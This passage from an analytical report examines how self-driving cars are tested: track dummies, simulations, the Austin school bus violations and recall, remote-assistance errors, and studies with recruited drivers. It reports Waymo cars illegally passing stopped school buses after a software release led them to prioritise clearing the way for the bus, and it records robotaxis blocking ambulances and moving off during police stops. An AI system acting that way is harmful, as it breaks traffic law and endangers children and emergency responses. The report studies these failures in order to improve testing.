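In Waymo's favour, the car was already travelling 8 miles an hour below the limit. But it had just made a turn, so its low speed may not have been a response to the school. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating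 whether the car was cautious enough given these conditions, and whether it obeyed the posted limits.

A track crew can easily test the car's reaction by pulling a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked SUV. To test whether the car is cautious before anyone runs out, testers could set up a queue of cars, a crossing guard and a few small figures on the pavement, and see whether it slows. Waymo could also check how fast its cars already drive past schools during morning drop-off, using recordings it presumably has. If the cars do not slow down, Waymo could find the problem before a child ran out.

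A staged scene may leave out some cues a careful driver would notice, such as a car door opening or a child looking across the road at a friend. Recordings of real drop-offs would better show which of these cues matter. But nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the girl was responding to the Waymo, so a test would not need a child who could react to it.

### Emergency scenes and hand signals

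Stopping sooner would have prevented the harm in Tempe and Santa Monica, but at emergency scenes stopping often causes harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented incidents in which robotaxis stopped badly or failed to respond to people in authority. Much of the trouble comes from the "minimal risk condition", the state a car is supposed to enter when it cannot safely continue. Typically it slows, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. This lowers the risk of a collision, but it relies on everyone else being able to get round the car.

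In March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting in Austin that had killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car blocked an ambulance heading to the scene until emergency workers moved the car by hand. Witnesses at a California legislative hearing in 2024 described similar cases, including a driverless car that hindered the police response to a mass shooting. Cars had also driven through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines when they should have stopped earlier.

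Most of the cases in this survey are more mundane than a car misreading a person. Of the eleven incidents in its table, one involves a delivery robot and another is the Cruise dragging, in which the car did the most harm when it started moving again. Three more involve emergency scenes, and two are police stops in which the car moved off, possibly two reports of the same event. In the other four, robotaxis stopped where they were in the way. About ten did so together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, and several pulled over during a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Tandon and colleagues call the table a small sample, so these proportions don't show how common each problem is.

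A fire crew could stage the Austin blockage in an afternoon on a closed road. They would need a robotaxi, an ambulance, flashing lights and something to make the car stop. The crew could follow a script, since the test would check whether the car leaves room for the ambulance and how long it takes to move when someone tells it to.

A police stop is harder to script. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that was driving at night without headlights. A tester could have caught the missing headlights in an empty car park. But when the officer walked away, the car moved forward a short distance before stopping again with its hazard lights on. The software may have treated the officer's departure as the end of the stop, or it may have been moving the car to a safer place. An actor following a script would have exposed this behaviour only if someone had thought to include walking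 away, which officers routinely do at traffic stops.

The same difficulty affects hand signals. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. If errors are independent, the system has about a 26% chance of misreading at least one of ten signals. The tests also used a limited set of standard gestures under controlled conditions, whereas at a collision at night there may be smoke and the officer may be holding a torch in one hand.

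Officers also react when a driver makes a mistake. If a car fails to move, the officer may wave harder, walk towards it, shout, or give up and direct the other lane instead. Each reaction changes what the car has to interpret next, and a set of recorded gestures would not capture this interaction. An outside review by the testing company TÜV Süd found that some robotaxis now in service can respond to traffic police. A developer needs officers who are free to improvise in order to find out how the cars cope when the first attempt goes wrong. Officers could volunteer to do this on a closed course, with no members of the public nearby.

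### Situations nobody imagined and situations nobody staged

A test can miss a failure because nobody imagined the situation that causes it, or because someone did but never tested the software in it. Driving on public roads is a good way to find situations nobody has imagined, but a slow and dangerous way to test those a company already knows about.

| Failure | Had the company foreseen the situation? | What could have revealed the failure |
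|---|---|---|
| Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman | Yes, it trained operators to expect jaywalkers | A dummy pushing a bicycle |
| Uber's operator watched her phone | Yes, it had caught 18 others breaking its phone rules | Watching real operators at work |
| A Cruise car dragged a woman underneath it | Unknown | A dummy under a stopped car |
| A Waymo stayed on a passenger's foot | Unknown | A dummy leg and a drill for remote staff |
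| A Waymo passed a school queue at 17 miles an hour | Very probably | A staged drop-off, or records of speeds near schools |
| A driverless car moved off during a police stop | Very probably, at least in general | An officer free to improvise |

Only the failures involving Uber's operator and the police stop clearly required a person who was free to act, and neither person had to be an unsuspecting member of the public. Remote staff in a Scottsdale drill would add a third case, but they would also be employees. The Tempe case also counts against the idea that having real people present is enough, because Uber's cars had repeatedly encountered jaywalkers and the company still had not required its software to handle them.

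These cases were chosen because someone did something unexpected, so they are a poor guide to how often people's behaviour causes failures. Ordinary crashes attract less attention. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in autonomous mode before Tempe, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. Santa Monica and Scottsdale were two of 78 serious crashes in Understanding AI's review, most of which began with another driver running into a Waymo. Investigators also have no reason to write up the many times someone does something odd and the car handles it. The Tempe case is also old, and the prototype involved handled pedestrians crudely even compared with what its developer was using a few months later.

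The right test for Uber's software looks more obvious after the Tempe crash than it did before. Even if Uber had sent a dummy across the road in the middle of the block, the car might have passed. According to the NTSB, the software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, provided it kept classifying her as a pedestrian throughout. The woman's bicycle probably made this harder. A simulation could also have missed the fault. When Volvo simulated how its own braking system would have performed, it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations. A simulation of Uber's software that made the same assumption might have supplied the correct label from the start and hidden the fatal error.

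A tester who did not know about the bicycle would have had to try many versions of the encounter. Four options each for the lighting, the person's clothing, what she carries, where she crosses and the car's speed give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 20 runs a night, a track crew would need 52 nights to run each one once, and a new software release could make some of the results out of date. Thatcham's engineers could start with a dummy with a bicycle because they already knew how the woman had died.

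## Closed-course tests and the Austin school bus case

A dummy and a closed road would have been enough to expose the worst software errors in Tempe and San Francisco, but a dummy cannot respond to the car. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a test session with real buses in a car park. This is better evidence that a fix needs a great many test runs than that those runs need real people.

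### Soft cars and pedestrians on a belt

NHTSA tests vehicles at a research centre in East Liberty, Ohio. *Advanced Test Tools for ADAS and ADS* (Albrecht, Barickman and Schnelle, 2021) describes the equipment there. Anything the tested car might hit has to be soft. The stand-in for another car is a soft shell that looks real to cameras, radar and lidar, mounted on a flat robot that follows a path by satellite positioning. The pedestrians are adult and child mannequins, some with moving limbs, on a platform pulled across the road by a motorised belt. A vehicle in no danger of a collision can be a real car, with robots working its steering wheel and pedals.

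Older equipment limited what testers could stage. Manahan and Forkenbrock (2020), in *Exploring the Practical Limits of Multi-Actor Test Track Evaluations*, list balloon cars among the early targets. Testers towed other targets behind a support vehicle, so the tested car could only run into them from behind. Newer targets can be hit from any angle, so testers can stage turns across oncoming traffic and conflicts at intersections. NHTSA considers it neither feasible nor safe to stage such near-collisions with real vehicles as targets.

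Albrecht and colleagues worked out which other vehicles and people a crew would need to test each of 20 manoeuvres. The most demanding manoeuvres need seven in total. Responding to emergency vehicles and buses takes one stationary vehicle and four moving ones, but no pedestrians. Responding to work zones and to a person directing traffic takes four moving cars and one stationary figure, who could not walk up to a car that failed to respond correctly, as a real officer might.

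Software controls all these targets in relation to the tested car, which drives itself. It adjusts them to keep the planned conflict on schedule, whereas a person would usually adjust to avoid the conflict.

### Timing a near miss

Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, ran tests of this kind on the University of Alcalá's automated car at a French proving ground run by the testing company UTAC. In one test, an adult dummy came out from behind a parked car, starting 6 metres to the side of the automated car's line and moving at 5 kilometres an hour. It needed 4.3 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path, and a car doing 40 kilometres an hour covers 48 metres in that time. The dummy has to set off when the car is 48 metres away so that the middle of the bumper will hit it if the car does nothing. In the run they describe,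 the car stopped 3 centimetres short of the dummy. The researchers took this as support for a 30-kilometre-an-hour limit in towns.

Timing a moving vehicle is harder. In a test of how the car responded to another cutting in, the tested car drove at 50 kilometres an hour and a soft car in the next lane at 10, so the gap closed at 11.1 metres per second. The soft car took a known time to change lanes. In the easier version, it started the lane change so that it would finish just as the tested car's front bumper reached its rear bumper. In the harder version, the tested car would reach it 1.5 seconds before the lane change was complete, leaving the tested car 1.5 seconds less to react.

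The university's prediction software recognised the lane change after 0.77 seconds on average. A simpler method took 1.56 seconds, and people take about 1.08. At that closing speed, the gap shrinks by nearly 9 metres in the 0.79 seconds between the two methods. UTAC reported that the university's car was the only one it had tested this way that avoided every collision in the harder version by itself.

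For an ADS, passing usually means not touching the target. The crew can repeat the same encounter after every software change, which isn't possible on a public road. But repetition is a slow way to rule out rare faults. By the rule of three, 20 clean runs show only that the car fails less than about 15% of the time in that encounter, and showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean runs. Track tests are much better for finding frequent faults or reproducing known ones.

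### When the car slows down too soon

Waymo's paper *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes what happened when the company put its own car through standard track tests. NHTSA and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, had designed the tests for systems that assist a human driver.

In one test, a child dummy emerged from behind two parked cars. The Waymo detected the dummy before it went out of sight, kept track of it, and slowed down before the dummy came out. The Waymo also slowed for the parked cars and a nearby intersection. To make it arrive at the required speed, the crew deleted one leg of the intersection and its stop sign from the car's map and covered the signs on the track. They also parked two more vehicles and put objects underneath them to block the car's view. In another test, a vehicle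 cut in front of the Waymo, and the crew reduced the cut-in distance from 7.5 metres to 3. The Waymo avoided contact in every run, with and without these changes.

Slowing early can spoil a test completely. If the car in the French test with the hidden adult had approached at 32 kilometres an hour instead of 40 after the dummy set off, it would have arrived about 1.1 seconds later. By then the dummy would have moved another 1.5 metres, out of the path of a car of ordinary width, and the car would have passed without reacting to it.

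Schnelle and colleagues concluded that nobody can apply the existing tests unchanged to an ADS like Waymo's, and they doubted that adapting them would be useful. That seems right for tests of last-second braking. But their changes also removed the car's reasons to drive cautiously, and the dispute in Santa Monica was about whether a Waymo had been cautious enough before a child appeared. A crew could instead leave the scene unchanged and score the car's speed on arrival. That score would still need careful interpretation, because some of the Waymo's caution came from the track. Without proper lane markings, it sometimes slowed because it could not distinguish parked cars beside it from cars waiting in a traffic lane.

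### What a dummy leaves out

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues set out to test prediction but found that their software had little to predict on the track. The dummies moved stiffly in straight lines, one at a time, against an empty background, so they were easy to detect and their paths were easy to forecast. In the most extreme case, the car detected the cyclist dummy from 100 metres away, and the dummy then rode straight on at a constant speed without turning its head, raising an arm or leaning. The team did not use its learned prediction methods in that test because there was nothing to anticipate.

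One pedestrian dummy did give a cue. It moved beside the road, stopped, and turned its head towards the car as if to make eye contact. The software recognised the face, and the car slowed smoothly from 40 kilometres an hour and stopped 6 or 7 metres away. Real pedestrians often look at a car and then stay where they are, so a car that always stopped after a glance would pass this test but stop frustratingly often in a city. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues recommend also testing encounters in which the dummy or soft car starts to move but does not complete the manoeuvre. In their test of this type, a soft car approached an intersection and turned off before crossing the path of the university's car. The university's car slowed at first, then about two seconds later predicted the turn and sped up again.

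The university's car had a green light on the outside to signal to pedestrians that it was going to stop. The tests could not show whether the light helped anybody, because the dummies crossed at programmed moments and did not react to the car.

The main strength of track tests also creates a weakness. If a developer knows exactly how a dummy will look and move, its software can become very good at that encounter while staying poor at similar ones. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues suggest adding random variation to the dummies' paths, using several dummies at once, and varying their clothing, height and skin colour. These changes would help with the dummies' stiffness and predictability. The only safe way the researchers saw to test interactions was to put real road users in a simulated environment.

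### The same scenario in simulation and on a track

A crew can also measure the reality gap on a track by repeating a simulated encounter with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont and colleagues searched for dangerous pedestrian crossings in simulation, then staged some of the simulated crossings on a test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there.

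About three in eight of the simulated failures were false alarms, while one in fifteen of the simulated passes failed on the track. The second rate probably does not hold for the many thousands of cases that a developer runs only in simulation, because the track tests covered a small selection of cases and not a random sample of everyday driving. It would be alarming if it did hold for all those cases.

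The comparison also doesn't test the effect of human behaviour, because the pedestrian followed a script in both settings. Any disagreement came from the car, its sensors, or the timing of the run. If the script was a poor imitation of how people cross, the simulation and the track test could agree with each other and still be wrong about how the car would perform around real pedestrians.

### A car that thought it was in the way

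The school bus fault was in the software that predicts what others will do, which is the part that tests with dummies check least well. In the United States, a school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must stop and stay stopped. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, and also not to hold up priority vehicles, which by its definition included public buses and school buses.

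These two aims had coexisted without causing the fault until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive past the flashing lights to get out of the way.

Engineers call this a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. The bus driver did not have to do anything unusual to cause it. A stationary bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out might have been enough, and a crew could easily have set that up on a track and repeated the test for each release. But the fault appeared only in certain circumstances, so a handful of runs could have missed it.

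The release reached most of Waymo's driverless cars in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known case of the fault. In October, its engineers investigated why its cars were passing more school buses than before and found the cause.

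By then the problem was public. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo came out of a side street next to a stopped bus and crossed in front of it, close to children who were getting off, then turned left and drove past the stop arm on the other side (NHTSA, 2025).

### Nineteen violations and a fix

Most of the evidence comes from Austin because its school district has cameras on all 519 buses. District police review the recordings and cite the owner of any vehicle that passed a bus illegally. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymos between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

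On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November, so that its cars would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company reported that it had validated the fix before installing it but did not describe the tests.

On 5 November, Waymo told the district in a letter that updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Austin ISD (2025), the school district, concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

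The district had good reason to be angry, but those five violations are weak evidence that the fix didn't work. They had all happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing it, so some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo may have erred by reassuring the district on the first day of an installation that took nearly two weeks.

Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo kept driving then, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

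The first violation that clearly came after the fix was on 1 December. The district's police chief told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*) that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, with students boarding, when the Waymo passed it. The lights had therefore not come on too late for the car to stop.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered software that Waymo had already installed in November, so it did not change how the cars drove. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo seems to have had two failed fixes, but if he means the November update and the December recall, he is counting the same fix twice.

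Waymo linked 12 citations to the "impeding" fault, the earliest on 25 September, but the district had counted 19 violations by mid-November, so at least seven had another cause or Waymo had not connected them to this fault. Any that took place in the first weeks of term would have come before the faulty release had reached most of the cars. Even a perfect fix for the fault would therefore probably not have ended the violations.

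The dates allow a rough estimate of how much changed in Austin. The last row of the table adjusts for school holidays and includes one incident that the NTSB lists for 14 January.

| Period | Software in Waymo's cars | Violations | School weeks | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November | Before the fix | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 17 November | Mixed | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 18 November to 14 January | After the fix | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |

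Before the fix was complete, Waymos were committing about 1.5 violations a week, a rate that would have produced seven or eight in the last period. Even at that rate, six or fewer would occur by chance about a third of the time, so we can't tell from these figures whether the fix helped. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson said the company had seen "material improvement" since the update. That could be true. If Waymo's cars were meeting more buses each week by December, the same number of violations would mean a lower rate per bus.

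### Four hours in a car park

In early December, the district offered Waymo the use of its buses and a car park. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said he provided seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two cars. For four hours, his staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. Yet he said that "after that, they had another two or three violations". The district recorded three violations between 11 and 19 December and another on 12 January.

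Waymo had real buses, real cars and willing staff on a closed site, yet the failures continued on public streets. The session counts as a test that missed the fault, and so as evidence that tests need the public, only if its purpose was to find out whether the software worked. Waymo described it as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". By that description, the company was recording how the lights of different buses look so that it could improve its software later.

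The car park recordings also probably came too late to affect the cars that illegally passed school buses on 11, 13 and 19 December. In the autumn, Waymo had needed 18 days to install an urgent fix in every car after deciding on it, even though its engineers had already written the changes.

Suppose, though, that Waymo had meant the session as a proper test, and each of the two cars had driven up to a bus every five minutes. They would have made 96 approaches in four hours. If the remaining faults caused a violation in one of every 300 encounters, the chance of seeing at least one violation in the car park would have been 1 − (299/300)⁹⁶, or about 27%. To be 95% sure of seeing one, Waymo would have needed about 900 approaches, which would have taken more than 37 hours at the same rate. The session would most likely have produced no violations even if the car park had perfectly reproduced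 Austin's streets, including children and traffic.

If the engineers had known what triggered the remaining violations, they could have recreated those conditions on the track and seen the failure much sooner. Engineers usually use tracks this way, but they first have to find the failure somewhere else. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded it. Waymo could have simulated the same approach to a bus many thousands of times, provided that the simulated buses looked and behaved enough like real ones.

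Unlike a street, the car park presumably had no other drivers going past the buses, and no children were running to catch them. If either had contributed to the later violations, more hours in the car park would not have helped, but the best-documented violation had a different cause.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, a five-lane road in Austin. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, shows that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

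Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver went past in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt.

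The ADS behaved correctly until a person gave it false information. Neither better prediction of what the bus would do nor the fix for the "impeding" fault would have prevented the mistake. Human behaviour did cause this failure, but the person worked in Waymo's own operation, more than a thousand miles from the bus.

An unannounced drill for remote agents, with cars and buses on a closed course, could have revealed this weakness, but it would again have needed many repetitions. If agents answered one question in 100 incorrectly, a session with 96 questions would have had a 62% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. Waymo could have learned as much without cars by sending its agents recordings of stopped buses and checking their answers.

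Requiring the same answer from two agents could also have made a single error less dangerous. If their mistakes were independent, an error rate of one in 100 would fall to one in 10,000. The real gain would be smaller, because a blurred or badly framed picture could mislead both agents. In a letter of 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance at stopped buses and the criteria for deciding that a car may proceed.

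The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has not suggested that the drivers who went past the bus influenced the car or the agent, though an agent who saw traffic moving freely might well have been more willing to believe that the bus was not loading. The driver behind the Waymo may have taken its departure as a sign that it was safe to go. A test in a car park with two Waymos and no other traffic could not reproduce either effect. Staff told to drive ordinary cars past a bus could reproduce the effect of passing traffic on the agent.

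### Were human drivers any better?

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. The sixth, a Waymo, had acted on bad advice, an excuse that not all of the human drivers had. The offence is common, and the Austin school district's police told Fox 7 Austin that they had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing school buses, 24 of them to Waymos.

Waymo's cars committed about one in 290 of the violations, so they do better than human drivers only if they make up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus in Austin. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 violations for a whole year. Waymo's 24 took place in less than half a year, so on that basis the threshold would be about twice as high.

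Waymo maintained that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly calculated that they did perhaps ten times worse. His estimate requires Waymos to make up only about one in 2,900 of those vehicles, or about one in 1,400 if the 7,000 covers a full year. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Settling the disagreement would require both that number and the same number for human drivers.

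The district's police instead compared repeat violations. About 98% of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo received 24. This comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because a fleet encounters far more buses than any single driver, and a person who encountered as many might also reoffend. But a company can respond to a violation by changing every car in its fleet. Koopman argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

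He also lists things Waymo could have done while it looked for a remedy. It could have put safety operators back in its cars, or kept the cars away from school buses by using the apps that show parents where the buses are. These measures would have protected children whatever the cause of the violations, which matters when the company has found one cause and does not yet know about the others.

### The recall query

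On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall has fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will also use the query to look for the causes of those later incidents.

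NHTSA's query is not a finding that the recall failed. Most of the incidents it counted came after the fix, but that could happen even if the rate had fallen by half. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before Waymo completed the fix, while NHTSA's investigation stayed open for nearly another year afterwards. People had also become much more likely to report a Waymo passing a bus. The total number of incidents might help, but *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that it is withheld from the public.

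Waymo says it has not received a school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In Austin, this is some evidence that the violations stopped, because the cameras on the buses would probably have caught any more, even allowing for the summer holidays. It is weaker evidence in places like Atlanta, where, as Koopman notes, the reports depended on somebody seeing the car. If the violations did stop in March, something Waymo changed during the winter may have worked, and the recordings from the car park could have contributed to that change.

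The causes of the later incidents will matter more than their number. If wrong answers from remote staff caused most of them, the November software may have worked as Waymo designed it to, even though the company's cars kept driving past school buses.

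## Experiments with recruited drivers and pedestrians

Recruited drivers and pedestrians can respond to the car, unlike the dummies on a test track or the parked buses in Austin. Experiments with them have shown that people learn to get round a car that tries to push in front of them, and that a car can leave other drivers confused and uneasy while seldom hitting them. These experiments provide much less evidence of collisions that tests without people would have missed, partly because most study how people behave and few test a working controller.

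### Real people and programmed cars

The safest way to test how a person and a self-driving car interact is to make the car virtual. *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for doing this at the University of Alcalá, whose automated car had stopped 3 centimetres short of a dummy. A participant wears a virtual-reality headset and walks around an empty space. Body sensors record the participant's posture, and an animated figure copies it in a simulated street, so the car's virtual cameras and lidar can detect a turned head or a raised hand.

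Simulating those sensors slowed the scene to two frames a second, far too slow for someone wearing a headset. The team therefore removed the sensors while the participant crossed, which allowed 18 frames a second, and added them afterwards in a replay. During the crossing, the car followed a program that made it either stop or drive on, so it could not react to the person. The replay can still test whether perception software recognises how real people stand and move.

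Scarì and colleagues found that studies of people's behaviour around automated cars mostly use cars with programmed movements, while engineers who design controllers to interact with people often test them only on simulated people. Few studies therefore test real controllers with real people.

Linked driving simulators let two people at separate steering wheels drive through the same virtual scene, and software can replace either driver without the other knowing. A real vehicle makes the encounter more convincing but limits how much danger researchers can safely create. Some researchers use no automated driving system and instead hide a human driver in a car that looks empty.

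### A controller that expects drivers to respond

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a controller designed to make a car drive less timidly by accounting for how the car's movements will change what another driver does.

The controller needs a model of what drivers want. To build one, the researchers recorded people driving in a simulator. They then looked for the weights on speed, distance from other cars and similar features that would make the recorded driving the best choice available, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. This gives a score *H*(*c*, *d*) for how good the next few seconds will be for the driver if the car follows plan *c* and she follows plan *d*. For each plan the car might follow, the controller works out her best reply:

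*b*(*c*) = the plan *d* that maximises *H*(*c*, *d*).

The car has its own score, *C*, and the controller picks the plan *c* that maximises *C*(*c*, *b*(*c*)). It carries out the first step of that plan, observes what the driver has done, and recalculates. This is a leader-follower game in which the car leads.

Suppose a self-driving car could pull into the lane just ahead of a human driver. Her penalty is 2 points for braking and 100 for a collision, so the controller predicts that she will brake, and the car pulls in. But she may be looking at her phone. If she fails to brake with probability *q*, and the car's penalty for a collision is also 100, its average penalty for pulling in is 100*q*. If its penalty for waiting is 3, pulling in is the better choice only when *q* is below 3%. A controller that always predicts that she will choose the action with the lowest penalty effectively sets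 *q* to zero. It can still back out if she does not brake, provided it detects this in time.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, added a way to reduce this risk. The car makes a small move, such as inching forward at an intersection, and uses the human driver's reaction to judge their attentiveness or driving style.

The method depends heavily on the driver model. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) compares people's driving with that of simulated drivers fitted to recordings of the same people, and finds large differences. Many of the simulated drivers collided. The model penalises a driver for entering a zone of fixed size around another car. When a real driver had entered that zone, the fitting procedure could match this only by giving collisions a low weight, so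 the simulated driver did far too little to avoid them.

Early tests of the controller on people were small. According to Scarì and colleagues, eight people took part in the evaluation of the 2018 version. They were either attentive or distracted, and saw the road from above. The researchers compared averaged paths mostly by eye and systematically analysed only whether the human gave way. Daofei Li and others later tested a different controller with 24 participants and recorded only 72 encounters.

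### Merging at Delft

Scarì and colleagues tested the 2018 controller on 20 people at Delft University of Technology, mostly students and researchers there. The participants sat in pairs, each with a steering wheel, pedals and a headset that tracked their eyes. In each trial, one car was on a single-lane highway and another joined it from a merging lane. Cruise control held the cars' speeds until the merging lane began, so that every trial started from the planned positions. A sound then signalled that the participants had full control.

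After ten practice runs against each other, each participant drove 40 trials, 20 against the other participant and 20 against the controller. The researchers had told them that they would face only each other, and noise-cancelling headphones kept them from discussing the trials. The cars had different colours so that participants could later describe a car's driving without knowing what had driven it.

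| Measure | With the controller, compared with a human driver |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 11 against 3, not a statistically significant difference |
| Who went ahead, participant on the highway | No significant difference |
| Who went ahead, participant merging | The participant went ahead less often |
| Time spent looking at the other car | Longer, in both lanes |
| Feeling of safety at the end of the merge | Safe less often, unsafe more often |

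Scarì and colleagues put the collision rates at about 1% with a human driver and 3% with the controller, based on 200 trials in each lane with each kind of driver. But when two participants met, the encounter counted as a trial for each of them, so there were apparently only 200 encounters between participants, compared with 400 with the controller. That would make the rates 1.5% with a human and 2.75% with the controller. Even if the controller were exactly as safe as a person, three or fewer of the 14 collisions would fall among the human encounters about a quarter of the time. Reliably distinguishing rates this close would take roughly 2,100 encounters of each kind, and therefore about 200 participants.

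The researchers left all 14 collisions out of the rest of their analysis because they wanted to understand typical merges. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a study of failures would start with those collisions. The paper does not explain how each one happened. The controller may have wrongly predicted that a driver would make room, or the driver may have misjudged what the controller would do. The team had also adjusted the controller's weights and its model of the car's motion to suit the new simulator, which could have caused some of the collisions.

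Participants joining from the merging lane held back more often when the controller was driving the highway car. They did not know the car was automated, so its driving must have caused this, not their opinions of self-driving cars. Scarì and colleagues take the longer looks as a sign of greater mental effort, but they measured total looking time, which would also have risen if encounters simply took longer to settle.

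Participants reported how safe they felt by pressing buttons on the steering wheel as they drove. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. One wrote that the green car, which the controller drove, "didn't know what he wanted to do". The questionnaire asked about colours, which may have prompted some of these answers. Of the 13, five said they had responded by taking the initiative, for instance by speeding up to merge ahead, and seven said they had become more cautious. If the controller applied the same driver model to both groups, its predictions would have been poor for at least one.

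The controller performed about as well as a person on the usual engineering measures. It completed its merges, and its collision rate was not significantly higher. The researchers discovered the confusion only because they had asked people about it and recorded where they looked.

### Drivers dressed as car seats

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to study people on real streets without building an ADS. The researchers hid a driver in a costume that looks like a car seat and trained the driver to imitate an automated car, so that from outside the car seemed to be driving itself. In a trial, 67 people met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most could decide whether to cross without any explicit signal, though it also mattered to them that the car showed it had detected them.

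Li, Currano and colleagues, in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, used the same trick on 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands, who also changed their behaviour around the car. Groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time. At the University of Nottingham, Large, Hallewell and colleagues, in *I, AV*, studied how 520 pedestrians crossed in front of a hidden-driver car as part of research into humanlike ways for a car to communicate.

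People may look longer at a self-driving car only because they are curious about the empty driver's seat, and that curiosity would fade as such cars became familiar. Not everyone reacts to the automation, because people in studies of this type have noticed the missing driver in only about 80 to 90% of encounters.

Passers-by who do not know about an experiment behave more naturally than people wearing headsets, and they include people who would never volunteer. But a hidden-driver study cannot reveal a fault in an ADS, because the car has no ADS and a human driver responds if a pedestrian does something dangerous. The results are useful for other tests, where they can replace old recordings as a guide to how often pedestrians step out in front of an automated car.

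The method also makes it harder to distinguish participants from members of the public, because researchers cannot ask pedestrians for consent beforehand without spoiling the deception. The pedestrians are in much the same position as people who meet a test car on a public road, except that an attentive human is driving the car.

### Do people take advantage of a predictable car?

Someone who encounters a hidden-driver car only once cannot learn how it usually behaves. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people encounter the same simulated car repeatedly. The car used a controller like Sadigh's, designed to slow the human driver down without a collision. Participants scored points for making progress along the road and for avoiding a crash.

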